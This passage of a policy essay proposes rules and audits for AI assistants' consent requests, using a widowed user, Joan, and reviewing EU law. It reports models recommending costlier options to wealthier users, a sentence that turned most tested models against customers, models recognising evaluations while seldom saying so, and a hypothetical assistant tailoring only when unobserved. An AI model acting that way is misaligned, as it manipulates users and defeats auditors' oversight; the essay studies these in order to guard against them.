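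*Systematic Timing Leakage Analysis of NIST PQDSS Candidates* (2025), a study of newer digital signature methods, warns that a biased set-up will produce false alarms. People who sleep badly may link their bank accounts at night, so the auditor should compare how long after the trigger each request arrives, not the hour. The auditor should also compare the full spread of times, because averages can hide a pattern. If Joan's requests go out equally often at nine and at five, and everyone else's go out at one, the average hour is the same. The study took about 100,000 measurements for each class of input. An auditor can collect that many only from test accounts, because a real person gets the request for standing authority at most twice a year.

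The system's choice of what to offer can also depend on the person. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) had 13 models act as personal agents choosing flights, health insurance and graduate programmes. The 32 invented users were all called Alex and sent the same requests, such as "I have a meeting in Chicago". They covered every combination of two possible values for each of five facts: finances, job, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. Each value appeared in 16 users, with the other facts balanced, so the researchers could measure the effect of one fact at a time.

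Across 325,000 runs, eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to wealthier users. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest gaps, at $198 for flights and $284 a month for insurance. Some models did this even when the user had asked for the cheapest option. Without that instruction, a gap might reflect a reasonable guess about what the user wants, but in a blind request it would be a leak even if the guess were reasonable. The equivalent for Joan would be a message with the standard wording but a spending limit chosen to suit her state of mind.

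Withholding financial facts shrank the gap for flights from between $92 and $198 to no more than $17. But withholding employment facts increased GPT-5.5's gap for insurance from $122 to $171 a month, apparently because it relied more on the financial facts that remained. Limiting how much a model could read also backfired in one case. Gemini 2.5 Flash's gap for flights was $91 when it could read the user's whole inbox and $175 when it could open only two emails, and it nearly always opened the two about money first. So if the company responds to a failed audit by withholding one more field, the auditor needs to run all the tests again.

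The company writes its own logs, so the auditor should check a sample against the messages on users' phones. Software inside the company could sort widowed people from others and give the auditor only the totals for each group, which would allow a comparison without exposing their records.

### Comparing how many people say yes

In an outcome test, the company randomly sends people either the blind request or an informed one, which draws on their records, and compares how many approve. If p₁ and p₂ are the two approval rates, the number of people needed in each group is about

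n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where 7.85 comes from the same standards as before. To detect 55% approval against 50%, this gives

7.85 × (0.2475 + 0.25) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,600 people per group.

The approval rate for AI agents' requests can be as high as 93%. Detecting 93% against 92% takes

7.85 × (0.0651 + 0.0736) / 0.0001 ≈ 11,000 people per group.

A one-point rise in consent, from 92% to 93%, means that one in eight of the people who would have refused has said yes instead. *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), a field experiment on cookie notices, had between about 2,300 and 4,200 users for each version it timed, which is enough to detect a difference of five points but not one.

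The company has to count everyone who receives a request, including those who ignore it. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020) found that people ignored a cookie notice more than three times as often when it appeared as a banner as when it blocked the screen, but those who answered accepted at the same rate either way. Suppose 1,000 people get each of Joan's two possible requests. If 600 answer the blind one and 300 of them accept, while 800 answer the informed one and 400 accept, the approval rate among those who answered is 50% both times, even though the informed request led to 100 more acceptances.

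A difference in approval between groups doesn't show a leak, because people respond differently to identical words. Perhaps 70% of recently widowed people accept the blind request and 50% of other people do, because bills are a new burden for the widowed. The useful comparison is between the blind and informed requests within each group. If the informed request raised approval from 70% to 82% among widowed people, and from 50% to 51% among everyone else, using the records would mainly be affecting widowed people's responses. The company could detect the 12-point rise with about 200 widowed people receiving each version.

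Equal approval rates don't prove that the blind version is blind. The AI's model of the person might have influenced both versions, or people might not read either one closely. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners who use AI agents, 47.7% of respondents believed they read permission requests carefully, and 33.6% said they skimmed them.

Unlike a swap test, an outcome test sends real people the kind of request that the rule is meant to prevent. The company should limit the test to permissions that are easy to cancel, and tell people afterwards which version they received. It would be hard to justify sending the midnight message to recently widowed people to measure how well it works.

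### Systems that recognize a test

A swap test relies on the system treating test accounts like real ones, but newer models can often tell when they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. Opus 4.6 disclosed that it had recognized a test in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 includes both a section on "metagaming" in evaluations and a test of fairness towards the chatbot's own users.

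A model that recognizes a test won't necessarily behave differently in it, and none of the audits described here shows a model hiding a tailored consent request. But a company could accidentally teach a model to do so. Suppose it trains its assistant on acceptances and also penalizes it whenever an audit finds a leak. The assistant might learn to stop tailoring, or to stop only when an account looks artificial, with no spelling mistakes and a one-page life story.

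The auditor can make the test harder to recognize by using copies of real records, with their owners' permission, and by running it in the same software that serves customers. The auditor can also study requests the system has already sent to real people, because those were not part of a test. For example, the auditor could check whether a classifier can distinguish requests to widowed people from requests to others with the same permitted fields.

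The auditor's job is simpler if the requester never receives Joan's records, because the auditor can compare the exact text the requester received for Joan and for Derek. If the two inputs are identical, the requester can't treat the two people differently, even if it detects that it is being tested. This is the practical advantage of building noninterference into the system rather than asking a model to behave as if it were blind. On questions about common misconceptions, Zhang and colleagues reduced the variation between identities by 77% when they removed the identity, but by only 11% when they told the model to disregard it.

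The auditor still has to confirm that the saved input is complete, including anything the surrounding software adds, such as a location or a stored memory. The assistant that fills in the form also has information about Joan and might recognize a test. If it can choose any of the entries, the swap test and the log check have to cover those choices too.

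## Writing the rule: which requests it covers and what the law already says

AI agents ask for permission so often that a rule on consent requests has to say which ones it covers. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed systems that let users set an agent's permissions. In May and June 2026 they also tried five commercial products: Claude, Claude Cowork, the coding agent Codex, ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode, and ChatGPT's agent mode.

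The commercial products tended towards one of two extremes. Some interrupted the user constantly. ChatGPT's chat mode, for example, required approval for every action that came under a permission policy, and the researchers found no way to approve anything in advance. Others passed the decision to a second AI model, which reviewed actions without showing the user much about how it decided. In agent mode, where ChatGPT controls a remote browser, users couldn't set permissions for the browser.

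Most of the 21 proposals guard against outside tools, or against a well-meaning agent that makes mistakes or obeys instructions hidden in a web page. Only one treats the agent's provider as a possible adversary. Michael and Roesner classify the systems by how users state permissions, how software turns these into rules, and how it enforces them. Their classification doesn't cover who words the prompt or what that writer knows about the user. Someone drafting a blind rule therefore can't borrow much from this work.

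### Where people approve nearly everything

Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of its permission prompts, the rate used earlier to work out the size of an outcome test. Tailoring such prompts to the user could raise approval by at most 7 percentage points. How much harm that would do depends on which prompts users refuse.

An approval rate of 93% doesn't show how many more bad actions an agent could get approved by tailoring its prompts to the user. Suppose the agent sends 1,000 prompts, of which the user ought to refuse 20, and the user refuses 70. If the user clicks through without reading and refuses at random, the 70 will probably include only one or two of the 20. About 18 bad actions then get through because of inattention, and perfect tailoring could add only one or two more. But if the user reads carefully and refuses all 20, tailoring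 could get all 20 approved.

The available evidence suggests that the careless case is common. *Let the Agent Do It?* reports that in the simulated day, when 113 people supervised an assistant's actions, a person explicitly approved most of the actions that overstepped what the assistant was supposed to do. In the study's own interviews and survey, software practitioners varied their scrutiny with time pressure, trust and the importance of the task. The researchers advise designers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may only show that the person is tired of being asked.

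When prompts are frequent and minor, then, a company would do more good by sending fewer of them than by making each one blind. A blind rule is more useful for permissions that are rare, last a long time or are hard to reverse. People are more likely to stop and think about these, so tailoring can influence a real decision. The practitioners drew their firmest boundaries around sensitive data, privileged access and destructive actions. It is also practical for a company to write and check a template for a permission it seeks once or twice a year.

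The argument's weak point is that small approvals add up. If an assistant asks Joan ten minor questions a day and tailoring raises her approval rate by one percentage point, she will approve about 37 more requests a year. Some systems also apply one answer to later requests. Two of the proposals that Michael and Roesner reviewed treat each decision as an update to the user's policy, and another predicts new permissions from a few past ones. A single tap at midnight could then decide a hundred later requests that Joan never sees. A company that wanted to avoid the rule could also split one large permission into many small ones.

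A rule can meet these objections without covering every prompt. It can count small permissions together once they pass a limit, and treat any answer that will decide later requests as a lasting permission.

### What the law restricts now

Most of the relevant law is European. Joan lives in Britain, which has kept its own version of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) but isn't covered by the EU's newer digital laws. For comparison, suppose she lived in Ireland.

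The GDPR has the most detailed conditions for consent, but they apply only to the use of personal data. Consent must be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous". A written request that also covers other matters must use plain language and keep the consent question clearly distinguishable. People can withdraw at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as agreeing. If a company offers a service only to people who consent to data use the service doesn't need, it will have trouble showing that the consent was freely given. These conditions concern how the company asks and what choice the person has, not what the company may know about the person when it writes the question. They also don't cover a request for permission to pay bills.

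Another part of the GDPR comes closer to a blind rule. A company may use personal data only for the purposes for which it collected them, or for compatible ones, and needs a legal basis for each use. Working out how to get Joan to say yes is a use of her data. A lawyer could argue that she talked about Tom to be listened to, and that using those conversations to win her consent is incompatible with that purpose. The company would answer that she asked for a personal assistant and that remembering her life is part of the service. A rule written for consent requests would settle the question before it reached a court.

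The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, forbids systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to "age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". It separately bans purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Both bans apply only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Joan is seventy-one, so the company might be exploiting her age, but widowhood isn't obviously a social or economic situation in this sense. The harm requirement is a bigger obstacle, because if the assistant pays her bills correctly, she may have suffered no significant harm even though the message manipulated her.

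The Digital Services Act and the EU's rules on political advertising directly restrict the use of personal data. Under the Digital Services Act, online platforms may not use profiling to advertise to children, or show anyone advertisements based on profiling that uses sensitive data, such as health, religion or sexual orientation. The ban on using sensitive data would cover what Joan has said about her knees more clearly than what she has said about her grief. But the Act wouldn't apply to the bill-paying request, because an assistant asking its own user for a permission is not a platform showing an advertisement.

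The political advertising rules, which have applied in full since October 2025, are stricter. Anyone who uses personal data to target an online political advertisement must have collected the data from that person and have their explicit consent to use it specifically for political advertising. The rules forbid profiling with sensitive data, even with consent. Someone who has already refused through an automatic setting generally shouldn't be asked again. These rules show that legislators can write a workable limit on inputs, but also that companies may withdraw instead of complying, as Google and Meta did when they stopped carrying political advertising in the EU.

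A rule on inputs can cover more than one kind of message. DWT (2026), an American law firm, describes an AI Agent Act that would give agents duties to their users that the users can't waive. One is not to use, share or keep user data for advertising, behavioural profiling or unrelated commercial purposes. DWT expects this could strain businesses that depend on advertising and push them towards subscriptions. The duty might stop a company from using Joan's conversations to sell her something. It is less clear that it would cover a request for permission to pay her bills, since paying them is part of the service she signed up for.

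### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which would cover more of this ground. It would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices, which the Commission describes as dating from before personalization and the data economy, and add new rules for digital markets. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions, and either may change the proposal. Christoph Busch, a professor of European business law, considers it the largest reform of consumer law in 20 years and thinks it fills gaps left by the Digital Services Act and the AI Act, including on AI agents that shop (quoted in Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, *Digitalregeln*, 2026).

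Article 10 would ban online interfaces designed or run in ways likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise to materially distort their economic behaviour. *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), on the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, explains that the wording resembles a rule in the Digital Services Act but would bind every trader with an online interface. An annex lists practices that would always be illegal. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) counts ten, including fake notifications, deliberately complicated ways to refuse, and repeated attempts to make someone reverse a decision. The ban on repeated attempts would support a limit on how often an assistant may ask Joan again.

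The midnight message could break Article 10, but an authority would have to show that it was likely to manipulate her. The proposal would make that somewhat easier by changing who counts as vulnerable. The present directive refers to infirmity, age and credulity, and Article 5(3) would add "any specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". A death five weeks ago seems to fit. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the recognition that a person's circumstances can make them vulnerable. Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, stresses that exhaustion, loneliness and money worries can also change how people respond to pressure. An assistant could easily exploit a few bad nights, but they might not be grave enough to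 meet the new test.

Articles 12 and 13 deal with personalization. Article 12 would extend the Digital Services Act's limits on advertising to other traders, so they could not target advertisements by using sensitive data to profile people, or by profiling anyone they know to be a child. Article 13 would ban prices personalized through profiling when they are likely to cause harm and the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the person is a child or vulnerable. Neither article would require a trader to collect more data to find out whether a person belongs to one of these groups.

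That last provision spares companies from having to investigate their customers, but it fits AI assistants badly. Joan has told her assistant that Tom died, but no employee has read the conversation. The courts would have to decide whether the company "knows" that she is vulnerable. A blind rule avoids this question because it bars the writer of the request from using Tom's death either way.

The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog also points out that Article 12 doesn't contain a general ban on personalized advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, though the Commission's preferred option in its impact assessment included one. In its memorandum, the Commission describes the proposal as a response to a mandate that covers online profiling, "especially where consumer vulnerabilities are exploited for commercial purposes". So the proposal restricts the use of sensitive data in advertisements,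 and leaves most other tailored persuasion to the general ban on manipulation.

Article 26 covers when an AI agent that makes contracts for consumers must ask them for confirmation. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), written by the law firm William Fry, explains how it would work. The first time someone uses such an agent, they would choose whether to confirm every contract, only those that meet criteria they set (such as a price above some maximum), or none. They could change the choice at any time. Whatever they chose, the agent would have to disclose any payment it receives for proposing a contract, or any other conflict of interest, and get the person's confirmation.

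The first-use choice would be one of the most important consent requests an agent makes, since one of the answers, "none", gives up all later confirmations. As William Fry describes it, Article 26 has no rule on what the provider may know when it words that question. An assistant that already had two years of Joan's conversations when it gained the ability to shop could use them to steer her towards "none". Article 10 would forbid this if someone could show that the steering was manipulative. The conflict-of-interest rule would also make an agent funded by commissions stop and ask about every commissioned purchase, and a person who gets many such questions may start approving them by habit.

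Article 26 probably wouldn't cover Joan's bill-paying request. It excludes financial services, and paying a bill under an existing contract isn't making a new one.

| Provision | Status | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, conditions for consent | In force | How a company asks to use personal data |
| GDPR, purpose limits | In force | The use of personal data, including for persuasion |
| AI Act, exploiting vulnerabilities | In force | The effect, if it causes or is likely to cause significant harm |
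| Digital Services Act, advertising | In force | Sensitive data, and any profiling of children |
| Political advertising rules | In force | Any personal data used for targeting |
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 10 | Proposed | The likely effect of an interface |
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 12 | Proposed | Sensitive data, and profiling of known children |
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 13 | Proposed | Profiling for prices, if harm is likely |
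| Digital Fairness Act, Article 26 | Proposed | When an agent may act without asking |

The provisions that restrict the use of data mostly concern advertising, and the broader ones restrict effects on people. An effect is harder to prove for a single consent request, because an authority would need to know how Joan would have answered a plain request. None of the provisions generally bans a company from using a person's records to choose the wording, timing and content of consent requests.

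If the proposal passes, it would apply 12 months after entering into force, and *Digitalregeln* cites a timetable that would make all of it binding by 2030 at the latest. Benton (2026), in *EU plans crackdown on unfair online practices*, reports that a separate enforcement reform could bring fines of up to 6% of a company's annual worldwide turnover. A company designing an assistant now might find it cheaper to build a blind requester early than to defend its tailored requests later, but the final text's requirements are still uncertain.

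### What AI developers ask of their own models

The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, bars them from steering users in pursuit of an agenda of their own, whether by psychological manipulation or by concealing relevant facts. Its only rule on tailoring covers politics. The models must not help manipulate the political views of particular people or demographic groups, but they may write persuasive political material for a general audience. This distinction is close to the one behind a blind request, and OpenAI could extend it to requests for permission.

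Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, covers persuasion in general. Claude should influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument. It may appeal to emotion or self-interest when the appeal is accurate and relevant, and it must not exploit psychological weaknesses. The constitution adds that if Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong.

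A model that followed either document faithfully would not send the midnight message. But both leave the judgement to the model, and the judgement isn't always easy. Joan does worry about being a burden to Claire, and the permission would spare Claire some trouble, so a model might decide that mentioning Claire is accurate and relevant. Neither document stops the model from using Joan's records to decide when to ask. The model has already read those records, and models are bad at setting aside what they have read. A company that builds a product on one of these models can also add its own instructions, like the single sentence that led most of the models in Jiang and colleagues' tests to act against customers.

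### A model clause

Here is a short version of a rule that a regulator could adopt, or that a company could apply to itself:

> 1. This rule applies when an AI system asks a person for a permission that would (a) continue after the task in hand or decide later requests, (b) commit more than £100 of the person's money or destroy something they could not get back, (c) let a company use the person's data for its own purposes, or (d) enrol the person in research. Smaller payments that the system proposes in the same month count together toward the £100.
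>
> 2. The company must not let anything it holds or infers about the person affect whether, when or how often the system asks, what it asks for, or how it words and presents the request.
>
> 3. The company may still use the event that triggers the request, the person's language and reading format, their own settings about when to ask them, their eligibility, and any fact without which the request would be false or would omit a material cost or risk. The company must publish these exceptions for each type of request and apply them to everyone alike. If the person asks what the request would mean for them, the system may use their records to explain, but must not take their answer during that explanation.
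>
> 4. The request must state who benefits, the limits, the duration, the risks, how to withdraw, and what happens if the person refuses. After a refusal, the system must not ask again for six months unless the person raises the subject.
>
> 5. The company must keep the exact text given to the writer of each request and a log of what triggered the request, and must give both to the regulator on demand.

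The rule makes an exception for people's own settings because the right permissions vary from person to person, as Michael and Roesner emphasize. If Joan has asked to confirm anything above £50, the system has to use that setting to obey her, but it must not use it to guess how cautious she is.

**Paying Joan's bills.** The request for standing authority falls under 1(a). The wording and timing of the midnight message both break the second paragraph. The plain message passes because the low balance, late charges and name on the electricity account are all costs or limits of the permission. A one-off electricity payment of £140 falls under 1(b). A £9 grocery order doesn't, but if the assistant proposes one most days, the twelfth in a month brings the total to £108 and the rule applies from then on. The company could avoid the trouble by making all payment requests blind, which would be simple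 enough with a template.

The threshold will still produce odd results, because £100 is trivial to some people and a week's food to others. Adjusting it to each person's income would require the data that the rule is meant to exclude, but Joan could set a lower limit for herself.

**Using conversations for training.** Suppose the company asks to train its next model on what Joan has written, a request that falls under 1(c). The company would be especially tempted to tailor it, because the company gains a good deal and Joan very little. A system with access to her history might write that her words about losing Tom could help other widows. The blind version needs almost no personal facts. It should tell every user that their conversations may include details of their health, family and money. Leaving out Joan's health because she might refuse would be the fault that the court found in *Montgomery*.

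The company has to explain how to withdraw consent. Removing one person's messages from a model that has already learned from them is difficult, so the request should state that withdrawing only stops future use. A blind request protects Joan's decision, but it does nothing for her daughter Claire, who appears throughout Joan's messages and hasn't agreed to anything.

If the company asks for consent on the day people open an account, they don't yet know what they will end up confiding. Asking after six months would be fairer, provided the delay is the same for everyone and the permission expires after, say, a year.

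**Enrolling a patient in a study.** Suppose a hospital is testing a new exercise programme after knee surgery and uses the assistant to invite patients. Paragraph 1(d) applies. Eligibility is an exception because the system has to use health records to find suitable people, but it should apply the study's written criteria and pass on only the result. Every eligible patient then gets the same invitation, which an ethics board has already read. A nurse visits participants every fortnight, and a system that knew Joan was lonely could mention how nice it would be to have someone to talk to. The blind invitation lists the visits as part of the schedule.

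The exception for material risks matters more here than in the other cases. A patient who takes blood thinners may face a risk from a fall that others don't, and should hear about it before agreeing. The investigators should list such conditions in advance, with a fixed sentence for each. They can't foresee everything, so the invitation should lead to a conversation with a member of the research team, as EU law already requires for clinical trials of medicines. The conversation won't be blind, and the clinician may be persuasive too, but the patient will know who is talking to them, and the clinician is professionally accountable. Bard's proposed moratorium would go further and keep persuasive AI out of the process.

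### Telling people that a request was personalized

A lighter rule would let companies tailor their requests as long as they disclosed it, for example by saying "We used your records to write this message". Lawmakers often choose disclosure. Under the Digital Fairness Act proposal, influencers would have to label their advertisements, and shopping agents would have to reveal their commissions. Disclosure costs very little and keeps the benefits of tailoring, such as a clearer explanation for someone who finds the standard text confusing.

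Disclosure probably protects people less than it appears to. In the small headset experiment, the chatbot's effect on opinions didn't clearly fall after people learned about the hidden sensing. Joan also wouldn't learn from a general label that the system mentioned Tom because it predicted that doing so would get her to agree. A company could tell her that, but the message would be absurd, and no company would choose to send it.

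Labels also lose their meaning when they appear on everything. If the penalty for a missing label is large and adding one costs nothing, companies will label every message, including the plain ones. Domínguez de Olazábal makes a related complaint about the proposal's approach to addictive features, which mostly requires companies to provide an off switch. She compares it with cookie banners, where companies made a legal protection hard to use and people's irritation then became an argument for weakening the law.

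A disclosure rule is not much easier to enforce than the blind rule. To catch a company that tailors its requests without labeling them, a regulator needs the same saved inputs and logs, and must also decide how much tailoring requires a label. Under the blind rule, the regulator only has to check whether the writer received anything outside the published list.

Disclosure suits requests the clause doesn't cover. If the assistant suggests a £9 grocery order because Joan usually shops on Thursdays, a short note, "suggested from your past orders", gives her all the information she needs, and she loses nothing by ignoring the suggestion. If she is about to hand over control of her bank account, a message written without her history protects her better than disclosure would.
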